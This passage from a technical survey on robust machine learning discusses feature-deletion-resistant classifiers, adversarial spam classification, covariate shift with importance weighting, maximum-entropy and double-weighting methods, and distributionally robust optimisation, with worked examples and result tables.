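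Because the linear program needs a lot of memory (16 GB for MNIST), Dekel and colleagues also offer a version of the perceptron algorithm, which reads one example at a time. For each example, the adversary deletes the most harmful features. The algorithm then adjusts the weights of the remaining features if there is any loss, and cuts back any weight above the ceiling. The final classifier uses the average of the weights from every step. Dekel and colleagues prove a limit on its error under attack, but the limit is loose. With 784 features, 14,000 examples and a ceiling of 1, the allowance for sampling error alone exceeds 100%. The FDROP papers contain no such proof.

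### Replacing a feature with noise

A greasy fingerprint on a scanner replaces the readings beneath it with meaningless values rather than zeros. Dekel and Shamir show that a classifier that can tolerate deleted features can often tolerate such corruption too, provided that the noise averages to zero and is independent across features.

Suppose a classifier has 10,000 features between -1 and 1, no weight exceeds 0.01, and noise replaces half of the features. The noise terms largely cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of at most 0.01 × √5,000, or about 0.7. If each intact feature contributes 0.001 to the margin on average, they contribute 5 in total. The intact features' contribution grows in proportion to the number of features, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number, so redundancy helps more as the number of features increases. On the breast cancer data,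 which has only 10 features, Dekel and colleagues found no significant difference between the methods under this kind of corruption.

An adversary who can write any value into a feature is much more dangerous, because it can defeat any linear classifier by making one feature with a non-zero weight enormous. In *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features Corrupted*, Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues (2019) counter this by taking a majority vote among classifiers trained on different groups of features. For example, they divide 900 features into nine groups of 100 and train one classifier on each group. Each corrupted feature can affect only its own group's vote, so four corrupted features leave at least five classifiers unaffected. If those five are right, the majority vote is right.

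The designer can also use ordinary test data to guarantee a limit on the vote's error under corruption. With 25 classifiers and five spoiled votes, the majority is still correct on any example that at least 18 classifiers get right without corruption. The limit is the share of examples that fall short of 18, plus an allowance for sampling error. In a task of recognising italic letters, Mesterharm and colleagues had an error of about 6% on clean data and could show that five corrupted features would raise it to at most 10%. More groups would tolerate more corruption, but each classifier would use fewer features and be less accurate by itself.

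### Training on random deletions

If features fail by accident, the designer may prefer to do well on average. In the first example above, with weights (0.9, 0.3, 0.3), the worst single deletion causes a loss of 0.4, but the other two cause none. If all three are equally likely, the expected loss is 0.13.

van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Marginalized Corrupted Features*, train for this average. They assume that each feature disappears independently with probability q and minimise the expected loss. A simple way to approximate it would be to add many randomly damaged copies of each training example, but for some losses a formula gives the result of infinitely many copies. For the squared error (y - w·x)², the expected value is

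(y - (1 - q)w·x)² + q(1 - q)(w₁²x₁² + ... + w_d²x_d²).

The second term penalises the squares of the contributions. For a given total score, it is smallest when all the contributions are equal, as they are in the FDROP solution for x = (3, 1, 1). So random deletion and worst-case deletion both discourage reliance on a few features, but only the penalty from random deletion weighs each feature by how likely it is to fail. A designer who knows that one sensor fails ten times as often as another can give each its own q.

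The exponential loss, exp(-y w·x), has a similar formula. Its expected value is the product over all features of

q + (1 - q)exp(-ywⱼxⱼ),

which replaces a sum over all 2^d possible deletions with d factors. For the logistic loss, the usual choice when a classifier should output probabilities, the same product gives an upper bound that is nearly as easy to minimise.

Dropout is a similar method for neural networks, in which the training algorithm switches off random units at each step. The later layers are not linear, so the average over deletions has no exact formula and the algorithm samples deletions instead.

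van der Maaten and colleagues compared their method with FDROP on all ten MNIST digits, using the full 60,000 training images and deleting up to 90% of the test pixels at random. Their classifier with logistic loss had a lower error than FDROP at every level of deletion. With half the pixels gone, training on random deletion cut the error of the ordinary logistic classifier by 60%. FDROP improved only modestly on the SVM's hinge loss. They conclude that it is better to plan for the average case, and consider the worst case very unlikely in practice.

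Their experiment supports the first claim for accidental failures. It deletes pixels at random, and their method, unlike FDROP, is trained for random deletion. The comparison doesn't show which classifier would do better against a spammer who removes the most incriminating words. The much larger training set may also help explain FDROP's modest gain, since its designers expected less benefit when data are plentiful.

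Average-case training can help even when no features go missing. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues, 2014), the longer version of the work, reports up to 22% fewer errors on intact Amazon product reviews. The best deletion probability q was around 0.8 or 0.9, so the classifier learned from reviews with most of their words removed. Like the tuned K in the spam experiment, q acted as a regularisation setting, not as an estimate of how many words future reviews will lack.

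### Other moves for the adversary

Deleting features is one of many changes that don't change an example's correct label. A handwritten 7, for instance, is still a 7 if it is tilted slightly or shifted by a pixel. In *Convex Learning with Invariances*, Teo, Globerson and colleagues consider all permitted variations of each training example and train on the worst one. FDROP is the special case in which the permitted variations are all the versions of the example with K features deleted.

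The only change to the bundle method is in step 1, where the algorithm searches the cloud for the variation with the highest loss. The designer can therefore use any set of variations for which that search is fast, without writing out a new quadratic program. One such set scales each feature by a factor between a minimum and a maximum. The worst factors are easy to find, because the adversary shrinks positive contributions and enlarges negative ones. According to Globerson and colleagues, this version did better than both FDROP and the SVM on the ECML spam data.

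Work on spam treated classification as a game before FDROP. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues observed that fraudsters and spammers change their behaviour to defeat a classifier, which people then rebuild by hand. They modelled an adversary who wants bad items to pass as good, computed his best strategy, and built the optimal classifier against that strategy. In their spam experiments, this classifier did much better than one trained in the standard way.

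Their adversary is closer to a real spammer than FDROP's. He can make more kinds of change, he gains only from spam that gets through, and the model can weight some mistakes more heavily than others. But finding the optimal strategy is computationally hard, so Dalvi and colleagues rely on approximations, whereas FDROP can solve its narrower game exactly.

Both models assume an opponent who knows the classifier in detail, which Lowd and Meek criticised as unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. The objection matters less for FDROP, because an opponent who knows less can't do more damage with K deletions than one who knows everything. His ignorance makes the protection stronger than necessary, but never too weak. A classifier that is the best reply to one particular strategy has no such assurance against an opponent who follows another.

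None of these opponents learns over time, but a spammer who finds that one word gives him away may drop it for good, then look for the next word that does. Dekel and colleagues accept that once enough features are lost this way, the designer must find new ones and train again. They think a classifier that spreads its weight across many features will last longer before it needs retraining.

### Is deletion a form of covariate shift?

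The title of the 2008 chapter, *An Adversarial View of Covariate Shift and A Minimax Approach*, refers to a change in the distribution of inputs between training and use while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Deleting a feature changes the inputs, but it may also change those label probabilities, depending on what information the feature gave about the label.

Suppose an inbox receives 500 emails, and the filter records only whether each contains the word "prize". Of the 100 that do, 90 are spam, and of the 400 that don't, 80 (20%) are spam. If every sender then stops using the word, all 500 emails look the same to the filter, and 170 of them (34%) are spam. The chance that an email without "prize" is spam has risen from 20% to 34%, so this is not covariate shift in the strict sense.

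The definition would hold if the other features contained everything that "prize" reveals about the label, and if the chance of deletion depended only on the original features. The second condition fails for FDROP's adversary, who sees the label before choosing what to delete. If only spammers drop a word, its absence becomes a sign of spam even if the word was redundant.

The broader term, dataset shift, covers any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, so it fits deletion without these conditions. Globerson and Roweis were more careful in 2006, when they described FDROP as going beyond the assumption that training and test data share the same "(conditional) distribution". The distinction matters in practice. If the label probabilities for each input stay fixed, a designer may correct for new inputs by reweighting the old examples. But after a deletion like the one above,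 no reweighting of the original emails based on the input alone would turn 20% into 34%.

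## What if the test inputs come in a different mix?

A hospital trains a diagnostic classifier on its own patients, and a second hospital with older patients starts to use it. If the same symptoms indicate the disease equally often at both hospitals, only the mix of inputs has changed, which is covariate shift in the strict sense. Unlike the loss of a feature, this shift has an obvious remedy, which is to give more weight during training to patients who resemble those at the second hospital.

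This remedy, importance weighting, involves no adversary. The weights can make training unstable, and sometimes they are not needed. In 2014, two groups of researchers studied these problems with different minimax games. The adversary chooses the weights in one game and how likely each label is in the other.

### Importance weighting and its variance

Write p_tr(x) and p_te(x) for the densities of the training and test inputs. The importance weight of x is β(x) = p_te(x)/p_tr(x), and for any classifier

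average loss on test inputs = average of β(x) × loss on training inputs,

because multiplying by β(x) replaces the training density with the test density. The designer can therefore minimise the weighted training loss, a method that Shimodaira analysed in 2000. It works only if every input that can occur in use can also occur in training.

Suppose a factory trains a fault monitor on 1,000 machines, 990 of an old model and 10 of a new one, but will use it on equal numbers of each. The weights are 0.5/0.99 = 0.505 for an old machine and 0.5/0.01 = 50 for a new one. The ten new machines carry half the total weight, so one more mistake among them raises the estimated test error by five percentage points. A common measure of the damage is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

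1,000² / (990 × 0.505² + 10 × 50²) ≈ 40.

The weighted average is about as noisy as an ordinary average over 40 machines.

The problem can be worse with continuous features. If a Gaussian feature keeps its standard deviation but its mean moves by m standard deviations, the average of β² over the training distribution is exp(m²), and the effective sample size is roughly n divided by this average. For 1,000 examples, this gives 368 at m = 1 and 18 at m = 2. At m = 3 the average is 8,103, which exceeds the number of examples. If the test variance is at least twice the training variance, the average is infinite. Liu, Fathony and Ziebart (2017) note in *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* that the known error bounds for importance weighting hold only when the average is finite.

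One way to reduce the variance is to flatten the weights, for instance by taking their square roots. In the factory example, this raises the effective sample size from 40 to about 600. But it also cuts the new machines' share of the total weight from half to 9%, so the designer gets a steadier estimate of the loss, but for the wrong mix of machines.

She must also estimate the weights, usually from unlabelled test inputs. One method is to train a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives an input an 80% chance of coming from the test sample, its weight is the ratio 0.8/0.2 = 4. For images, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) points out that exact weights would require the joint distribution of all the pixels, and uses known proportions of cats and dogs instead.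 *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) studies ratios with no upper limit, and *TILT* (2026) corrects for the shift without modelling the ratio separately.

### When does weighting help?

Suppose machines run cool, normal or hot, and all the cool and hot ones are faulty. A monitor with one temperature threshold can catch only one of these two groups. If 20% of the training machines are cool, 50% normal and 30% hot, the best monitor flags the hot ones and has an error of 20%. But in use, 40% of machines are cool and 10% hot, so this monitor is wrong on 40% of them, while one that flagged the cool machines would be wrong on 10%. Weighting the cool training machines by 2 and the hot ones by 1/3 would lead the designer to choose the monitor that flags cool machines.

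A monitor with two thresholds could flag both groups without error, so it would be the best choice for every mix and weighting would make no difference. The harm in the example comes from the combination of the shift and a family of classifiers too simple for the task.

Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014), in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, turned this observation into a test. Their adversary chooses the weights of the n training examples, and the designer solves

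minimise over (w, b) the maximum over weights of (1/n) × the sum of weight × loss,

plus a penalty on w. To stop the adversary from putting all the weight on one bad example, they require the weights to have the form

a₁k₁(x) + ... + a_mk_m(x), with every aⱼ between 0 and B,

and to average 1 over the training set. Each k can pick out a group, such as women or patients over 70, or be a smooth bump around one data point. Finding the worst weights for a given classifier is a linear program. If the loss is convex in w and b, so is the whole training problem.

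A classifier is a dominant strategy if, for every mix the adversary can create, no other classifier in the family has a lower loss. When one exists and there is plenty of data, ordinary unweighted training finds a dominant strategy, so the designer doesn't need weights. This is because the loss is linear in the adversary's coefficients.

1. Take the loss of the unweighted solution minus the loss of the dominant strategy. This difference is linear in the coefficients and never negative.
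2. When all the weights equal 1, the difference is zero, because the unweighted solution has the lowest loss there.
3. If the adversary can move away from equal weights in every direction and its opposite, a linear function that is zero there and never negative must be zero everywhere.

The test compares the worst-case loss of the unweighted solution with that of the minimax solution. If the two losses differ, no dominant strategy exists, and weighting can help for some mixes. For the single-threshold monitor, suppose the adversary can set the share of cool machines between 15% and 45%, with normal machines fixed at 50%. The monitor that flags hot machines has an error of 45% in the worst case, compared with 35% for the one that flags cool machines. This ten-point gap shows that the family is too simple for this range of mixes.

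Equal losses are weaker evidence. If the cool share can vary between 10% and 40%, both monitors have a worst-case error of 40%, yet neither is dominant. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen, but they call such cases contrived and found none in their experiments.

Wen and colleagues applied the test to eight standard classification data sets, to fuel consumption data for cars from three cities, and to survival times for 1,523 cancer patients. With linear models, the two losses differed significantly only for the liver disorder data and the cars. With a Gaussian kernel, which allows curved relationships, no significant difference remained. When they then shifted the test inputs, weighting reduced the loss on the sets that the test had flagged. Where a linear model already worked well, weighting did not significantly reduce the loss and sometimes increased it. The car data provide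 the best evidence because the shift between cities was real. For the other classification sets, they created the shift using their own adversary's weights.

The result of the test depends on how strong the adversary is. Wen and colleagues chose a medium width for the bumps because a weak adversary would have found problems in none of the data sets and a strong one in all of them. So a designer still needs to know roughly which shifts to expect, such as a change in the proportion of women.

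Later theory supports the link to model choice. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that unweighted maximum likelihood is minimax optimal for a large class of problems in which the family contains the true relationship. No method can improve on it by more than a constant factor in these problems. Weighted maximum likelihood is optimal under certain worst-case forms of misspecification. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) points out that misspecification occurs in practice, so designers can't assume that the family contains the true relationship.

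Importance weights may also have little effect because large neural networks can fit nearly every training example. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) found that the weights mattered early in training but their effect faded. After enough training, most weight ratios between 256:1 and 1:256 gave results indistinguishable from no weighting. Penalizing the network's squared parameters restored some of the effect. One explanation, from *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021), is that training on separable data converges to the maximum-margin solution whatever the importance weights are. Such a network can still fail under covariate shift, because fitting the training examples does not ensure correct answers for inputs where there were few of them.

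Recent work also limits what a weight-choosing adversary can do. *Distributionally Robust Coreset Selection under Covariate Shift* (2025) assumes only that the test mix lies within a specified range, and selects a small subset of the training data with a performance guarantee over that range. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (2026) concerns programs that learn to act by imitating recorded behaviour. Letting the adversary choose any mix of situations is too pessimistic in that setting, because no way of acting would produce some of those mixes. The method therefore excludes mixes that could not occur.

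### The maximum-entropy game

If the designer has unlabelled inputs from the second hospital, she knows the new mix at least roughly. She is less sure about the labels of patients unlike those in her training data. Liu and Ziebart (2014), in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, therefore fix the test mix and let the adversary choose the probability of each label given the input. These probabilities must be the same in training and in use, so the adversary's choice must agree with statistics measured on the training data.

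The loss is the log loss, -log₂ of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A forecast of 50% gives a loss of 1 bit whichever label is correct. A forecast of 80% gives a loss of 0.32 bits if the predicted label is correct and 2.32 bits if it is wrong.

The solution comes from a simpler game without inputs, which Grünwald and Dawid (2004) analyse in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*. A decision maker announces a probability distribution q for an outcome. Nature then picks the true distribution from the set of distributions under which the average of a function t(outcome) equals a known value τ. The entropy of a distribution is the lowest possible expected log loss under it, which the decision maker achieves by announcing that same distribution. Grünwald and Dawid show that the minimax announcement is p*, the highest-entropy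 distribution in the set.

The proof is short. Under mild conditions, p* has the form

p*(outcome) = exp(a₀ + a·t(outcome)).

The expected log loss of p*, in natural logarithms, is therefore -a₀ - a·τ for every distribution Nature may pick, because t has the same average τ under all of them. This constant is the entropy of p*. If the decision maker announces any other q, Nature can pick p* and cause a higher expected loss. With two outcomes and no known averages, p* is an even split with a loss of 1 bit.

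Topsøe had made the connection for log loss by 1979, and Grünwald and Dawid extended it to other losses. They neither recommend nor criticise the principle, but warn that minimax methods have problems of their own.

### Confidence scaled by the density ratio

For a classifier, the adversary chooses P(y|x) for every input. In Liu and Ziebart's game, the minimax classifier solves

maximise the average entropy of P(y|x) over test inputs,

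subject to the average of f(x, y) over training inputs, with labels drawn from P(y|x), being c.

The list of functions f might include the label itself and its product with each feature, and c holds their averages in the training data. The entropy is averaged over test inputs but the constraint over training inputs, which is why a density ratio appears. Give the constraint a vector of multipliers θ and set the derivative with respect to P(y|x) to zero:

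-p_te(x)(log P(y|x) + 1) + p_tr(x)θ·f(x, y) + (a term that depends only on x) = 0.

Dividing by p_te(x) gives

log P(y|x) = r(x)θ·f(x, y) + (a term that depends only on x), with r(x) = p_tr(x)/p_te(x).

The ratio r(x) is the inverse of the importance weight. With labels +1 and -1 and the statistics above, the log-odds of label +1, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by that of label -1, are

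r(x)(w·x + b).

If r(x) = 1 everywhere, this is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting probabilities with a linear score. Otherwise the classifier is less confident where test inputs are more common than training inputs. The table shows a score of 2 at three ratios.

| Training density / test density | Log-odds | Probability of label +1 | Loss if the label is +1 | Loss if it is -1 |
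|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.18 bits | 3.07 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.86 bits | 1.15 bits |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.505 | 0.99 bits | 1.01 bits |

Where there are no training inputs, the forecast is 50%. Where the ratio is 3, the same score gives a forecast of 99.8%. An overconfident mistake there adds less to the average loss because such inputs are less common in use than in training.

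As in the game without inputs, the expected loss is the same for every choice the adversary is allowed to make. The factor r(x) turns the test average of θ·f into a training average, which the constraint fixes at θ·c. The true label probabilities are one of those choices, so if the densities and statistics are exact, the designer can calculate her expected test loss without any test labels.

Training is a convex problem. The slope of the test loss is the difference between two training averages of f, one using the recorded labels and the other using the classifier's forecasts. No training example receives a large weight.

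Importance weighting is the special case in which the designer assumes that the weighted training averages are also correct for the test inputs. She can then put the constraint on the test distribution, so the ratio disappears and the solution is weighted logistic regression. Both methods minimise log loss, but weighting relies on more assumptions about how the statistics carry over to the new mix.

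### Is the caution worth it?

Liu and Ziebart argue that changing the labels of a few examples at the edge of the training data would barely affect the measured statistics. The data therefore provide little evidence about that region, and a classifier that makes confident forecasts there is relying on the shape of its formula. The formula may still be right. If overheating causes faults in old machines, for example, it may well do so in new ones. In the table, a forecast of 0.88 has a lower expected loss than an even split whenever label +1 is correct more than about 72% of the time.

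The experiments in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* used biased training samples drawn from four data sets and were repeated 50 times. The author response in the paper's NeurIPS reviews gives these average losses, in bits, on unbiased test samples.

| Data set | Liu and Ziebart's classifier | Weighted logistic regression | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursery | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
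| Car | 0.78 | 1.25 | 1.24 |
| Mushroom | 0.95 | 2.98 | 3.90 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.97 | 1.17 | 1.12 |

Splitting the probability evenly between the two labels would give a loss of 1, and a reviewer objected that most of the results were only marginally better. The objection is fair for the mushroom and tic-tac-toe data, where losses of 0.95 and 0.97 correspond to giving the correct label a probability of about 52% and 51%. Liu and Ziebart replied that an even split is hard to beat when the other methods do much worse, and that real systems need classifiers that can indicate when they are uncertain. They also pointed out that a heavy enough penalty would bring any of the methods to a loss of 1, so the worst figures for logistic regression partly reflect penalties too light for the shift.

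Extrapolation worked on the nursery data, and the cautious classifier did worse. Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on what happens to an uncertain case. A forecast of 50% is useful if a doctor can order another test, but a system that must act immediately would have to choose at random.

The ratio r(x) is also a poor measure of how much evidence there is. In the factory, r is 1/50 for the new machines, so a score of 2 becomes a forecast of 51%. With 10,000 new machines among a million training examples, the ratio would still be 1/50, even though 10,000 examples are plenty. A larger sample doesn't make the forecasts less cautious if the statistics stay the same. But if the designer adds the fault rate among new machines to the statistics, and 90% of the new machines in training were faulty, the adversary must match that rate and the forecast for new machines averages 90%.

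The kernel version by Liu and colleagues adds many such statistics at once. They prove that, with a suitable kernel and exact density ratios, the error approaches the lowest possible as the training set grows. They tested it against kernel logistic regression with importance weights. The table's second column shows the loss of a forecast that gives every class the same probability.

| Data set | Equal probabilities | Robust, loss | Weighted, loss | Robust, accuracy | Weighted, accuracy |
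|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 2.00 | 1.92 | 87.69 | 38% | 33% |
| Segment | 2.81 | 2.53 | 83.75 | 71% | 37% |
| Sat | 2.81 | 2.44 | 111.57 | 33% | 28% |
| Abalone | 1.585 | 1.58 | 6.91 | 46% | 42% |
| MNIST 3 or 8 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 88% | 86% |
| MNIST 7 or 9 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 87% | 86% |

The weighted method's huge losses come from forecasts that were nearly certain and wrong. Its accuracy was usually only a few points lower than the robust classifier's, so robustness helps here mainly by preventing extreme forecasts. On Segment, the robust classifier chose the right one of seven classes 71% of the time, yet its loss was close to that of equal probabilities. A forecaster with the same accuracy who always gave the chosen class 71% and split the rest evenly would have had a loss of about 1.62. The robust classifier's labels were much more accurate than its probabilities implied,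 which can happen because multiplying all the scores for an input by the same positive ratio never changes which class has the highest probability.

### Other losses and feature-specific assumptions

Liu and Ziebart acknowledge in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) that their original classifier can be too conservative, especially with many features. It may then predict nearly equal probabilities for much of the test data. They made two changes.

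The first was to minimise the worst-case probability of error directly when accuracy is the goal. For each input, the designer and the adversary play a small game over the labels, and a linear program can solve it. With 100 training and 100 test examples from each of four data sets, the accuracies were as follows.

| Data set | Robust to the shift | Same game, shift ignored | SVM | Weighted SVM |
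|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 83.4% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Vertebral | 82.3% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Vehicle | 54.7% | 53.5% | 49.7% | 49.7% |
| Spam | 75.7% | 71.1% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

Importance weighting did not change the SVM's accuracy. Correcting for the shift raised the adversarial method's accuracy by 1.2 to 4.6 percentage points. On the vertebral and vehicle data, most of that method's advantage over the SVM came from the adversarial loss rather than the shift correction.

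The other change lets the designer make different assumptions about different features. Suppose the new machines run at unusual temperatures but vibrate much like the old ones. The density ratio might be 0.01 for both features together and 0.8 for vibration alone. If each feature adds 1 to the score, the original classifier multiplies the total of 2 by 0.01, which gives log-odds of 0.02 and a forecast of 50.5%. If the designer assumes that the relationship between vibration and faults carries over to the new machines, she can multiply vibration's part of the score by 0.8 instead. The log-odds become 0.01 + 0.8 = 0.81, and the forecast rises to 69%.

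On documents in several languages, this version had clearly lower losses. In one experiment, the training data had English and French versions of documents and the test data had German and French versions, so only French appeared in both. This version's loss was 1.88, compared with 2.44 for the original robust classifier, 10.39 for importance weighting and 11.04 for plain logistic regression. Assigning equal probability to each of the six categories would give a loss of 2.58.

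The spam results show that the guarantee can fail. The original robust classifier had a loss of 1.80, although giving spam and legitimate mail equal probability would have a loss of at most 1. With exact densities and statistics, the classifier's expected loss could not exceed that of equal probabilities, so estimation error is the likely cause. The feature-specific version had a loss of 0.85 and importance weighting 0.97. However, the feature-specific version relies on an assumption about which features carry over. If new machines vibrate in the same range as old ones but for different reasons, its extra confidence is misplaced.

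### Weighting both samples

Importance weighting puts the whole correction on the training examples, and Liu and Ziebart's classifier puts it all on the test inputs. Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023), in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, divide it between the two. They give each training input a weight β(x) and each test input a weight α(x), chosen so that

α(x)p_te(x) = β(x)p_tr(x).

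Averages weighted by β over the training distribution then equal averages weighted by α over the test distribution. One solution caps the training weights at a constant C:

β(x) = min(p_te(x)/p_tr(x), C) and α(x) = min(C p_tr(x)/p_te(x), 1).

The equation holds even where only one of the two densities is zero, so neither sample has to cover the other. These weights define the uncertainty set of a minimax risk classifier, which contains the distributions whose inputs follow the test mix and whose α-weighted statistics are close to the β-weighted averages in the training data. For log loss, α(x) multiplies the log-odds, as r(x) did.

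In the factory, setting C = 10 lowers the weight of each new machine from 50 to 10 and sets α = 0.2 for new machines in use. The effective sample size rises from about 40 to 287. A score of 2 for a new machine now gives a forecast of 60%, compared with 88% under importance weighting and 51% under the fully cautious classifier.

More generally, let B be the largest density ratio and set C = B/√D for some D ≥ 1. Segovia-Martín and colleagues prove a bound in which the estimation error shrinks as if there were D times as many training examples. With B = 50 and C = 10, D is 25. The actual gain in the factory is about sevenfold rather than 25-fold because the bound depends only on the largest weight.

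They choose D by computing the guaranteed error for several values and taking the value with the lowest error. Ordinary cross-validation would be misleading, since the held-out examples come from the training mix. When the densities are unknown, they find both sets of weights with a quadratic program that makes the two weighted samples as similar as possible under a kernel. With D = 1, this reduces to kernel mean matching, an established method for choosing only the training weights.

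They compared their method with five others in 21 scenarios. Sixteen came from four small data sets in which they created the shift by sampling. The other five used newsgroup messages, with training and test messages from different periods. When their method used classification error as its loss, it had the lowest error or tied for it in 17 scenarios. In the other four, a flattened form of importance weighting was best or joint best, and it beat their method by at most two percentage points. Their method's lead over flattened weighting on the newsgroup messages was much larger than that.

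| Newsgroup task | Importance weighting | Liu and Ziebart's method | Kernel mean matching | Double weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing or science | 41% | 42% | 40% | 22% |
| Computing or talk | 37% | 40% | 34% | 11% |
| Recreation or science | 43% | 42% | 41% | 17% |
| Recreation or talk | 40% | 41% | 38% | 15% |
| Science or talk | 41% | 41% | 39% | 20% |

These results are impressive because the shift is real, but the second set of weights may not fully explain them. The other methods had errors of 34% to 43% on tasks where guessing gives about 50%, which suggests that they worked poorly with 1,000 features and 1,000 training examples. The methods also differ in how their penalties were set, and the main comparison omits a classifier that doesn't correct for the shift. On the small data sets, where the other methods worked reasonably well, double weighting was often only one or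 two percentage points better than the best of them.

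## Is it enough to guard against every distribution close to the training data?

Every method for handling a change in the mix of inputs needs either a sample of test inputs or a list of the groups whose shares may vary. A designer who has neither could let the adversary choose any distribution close enough to the training data. This is a form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the worst expected loss over a set of distributions.

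The protection depends on how the designer measures closeness. With a divergence, the adversary can only reweight the training examples, while with the Wasserstein distance it can also move them to points outside the training data.

### Reweighting the observed examples

Give each training example a weight r, and let the weights average 1. An f-divergence measures how unequal the weights are by the average of f(r), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The adversary may choose any weights for which

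average of f(r) ≤ δ,

so the uncertainty set is a ball of radius δ around the training distribution. The Kullback-Leibler divergence uses f(r) = r ln r, and the Pearson divergence uses f(r) = (r - 1)². An input that is missing from the sample has no weight to increase, so no distribution in the ball contains it.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, give formulas for the worst weights. In the Kullback-Leibler ball, they are proportional to exp(loss/γ), where the constant γ depends on δ. In the Pearson ball, they rise in a straight line with the loss. If δ is small enough that none of them becomes negative,

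worst expected loss = mean loss + √(δ × variance of the losses).

For instance, four examples with losses 0, 0, 1 and 3 have a mean loss of 1 and a variance of 1.5. With δ = 0.24, the worst weights are 0.6, 0.6, 1 and 1.8, and the weighted mean loss is 1.6.

A simpler set allows any weights up to 1/α. The adversary then gives weight 1/α to the fraction α of examples with the highest losses and drops the rest. This gives the average loss on the worst fraction α, known in finance as the conditional value at risk (CVaR). With α = 1/2, the adversary doubles the weights of the last two examples, and the loss is (1 + 3)/2 = 2.

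To train against this adversary, the designer replaces the maximum over weights with a minimum, as in FDROP. Because the weights average 1, for any number η

weighted mean loss = η + average of r × (loss - η).

No weight exceeds 1/α, so the right side is at most

η + (1/α) × average of max(0, loss - η).

The minimum of this expression over η is the CVaR. At η = 1 only the last of the four examples has a loss above η, and the expression equals 1 + 2 × 2/4 = 2. At η = 2 it equals 2.5, which is a valid but looser limit. If the loss is convex in w and b, the expression is convex in w, b and η together, so the designer can minimise over all three at once.

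The Pearson ball has a similar dual. The average of r² is at most 1 + δ, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the worst expected loss is the minimum over η of

η + √(1 + δ) × √(average of max(0, loss - η)²).

For the four losses and δ = 0.24, the best η is -1.5, and the expression equals -1.5 + 3.1 = 1.6, as before. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) gives the general version, with other powers in place of the square.

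### Moving the examples

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least movement needed to turn one into the other, where moving some probability counts as its amount times the distance it travels. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017) defines the distance between two examples as ‖x - x′‖, plus κ if their labels differ. The adversary may choose any distribution within Wasserstein distance ρ of the training sample, so it can split an example's probability and move only part of it.

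The dual form introduces a price λ ≥ 0 for each unit of transport. The worst expected loss is the minimum over λ of

λρ + the average, over training examples, of the largest value of (loss after a move - λ × cost of the move).

Take a linear classifier with the hinge loss, and suppose that labels cannot change (κ = ∞). Moving an input by a distance t can raise its loss by at most t‖w‖*, where ‖w‖* is the dual norm. If λ is below ‖w‖*, the adversary gains without limit by moving inputs further and further. If λ is at least ‖w‖*, no move pays, and only the recorded loss remains. The best price is therefore λ = ‖w‖*, which gives

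worst expected loss = average hinge loss + ρ‖w‖*.

Xu and colleagues obtained the same penalty for SVMs by giving the adversary a shared budget, but they needed training data that no linear classifier could separate. That condition is unnecessary if the adversary can split examples. In the earlier one-dimensional example with w = 20, b = -8 and a budget of 0.4, the penalty formula gave 8, but an adversary who moved whole points could cause a total loss of at most 7. An adversary who can split points can take a tenth of a point with margin 2 and move it by 4. That piece's margin falls to -78 and its loss rises to 79, which adds 7.9 to the total because the piece has a weight of one tenth. Moving smaller pieces further brings the total arbitrarily close to 8.

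The formula thus describes an adversary who moves a tiny amount of probability far outside the data, which is possible only if inputs are unbounded. For bounded inputs, such as pixel intensities, the penalty may overstate the worst case. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give a convex program that accounts for the bounds.

They also object that setting κ = ∞ treats every recorded label as correct. A finite κ lets the designer guard against wrong labels too. Suppose λ = 2 and κ = 1. An example with margin 3 has no hinge loss as recorded. Flipping its label raises the loss to 4 but incurs a penalty of λκ = 2, so the example contributes 2 to the average in the dual. At κ = 3, the adversary would leave the label alone because the penalty of 6 would exceed the loss.

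The radius is harder to justify. For a ball to be likely to contain the true distribution, its radius can shrink no faster than N^(-1/(n+1)) for N examples and n features. With ten features, halving the radius takes about 2,000 (2¹¹) times as many examples. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues cite a result that radii proportional to 1/√N are the best choice as N grows, although those balls are too small to contain the true distribution with a fixed confidence. The penalty can therefore work well without the guarantee that motivated it.

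### Why a divergence ball can leave the choice unchanged

A designer who wants few mistakes cares about the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. Hu and colleagues showed that for this loss, the same classifier is best with or without protection against the distributions in a divergence ball.

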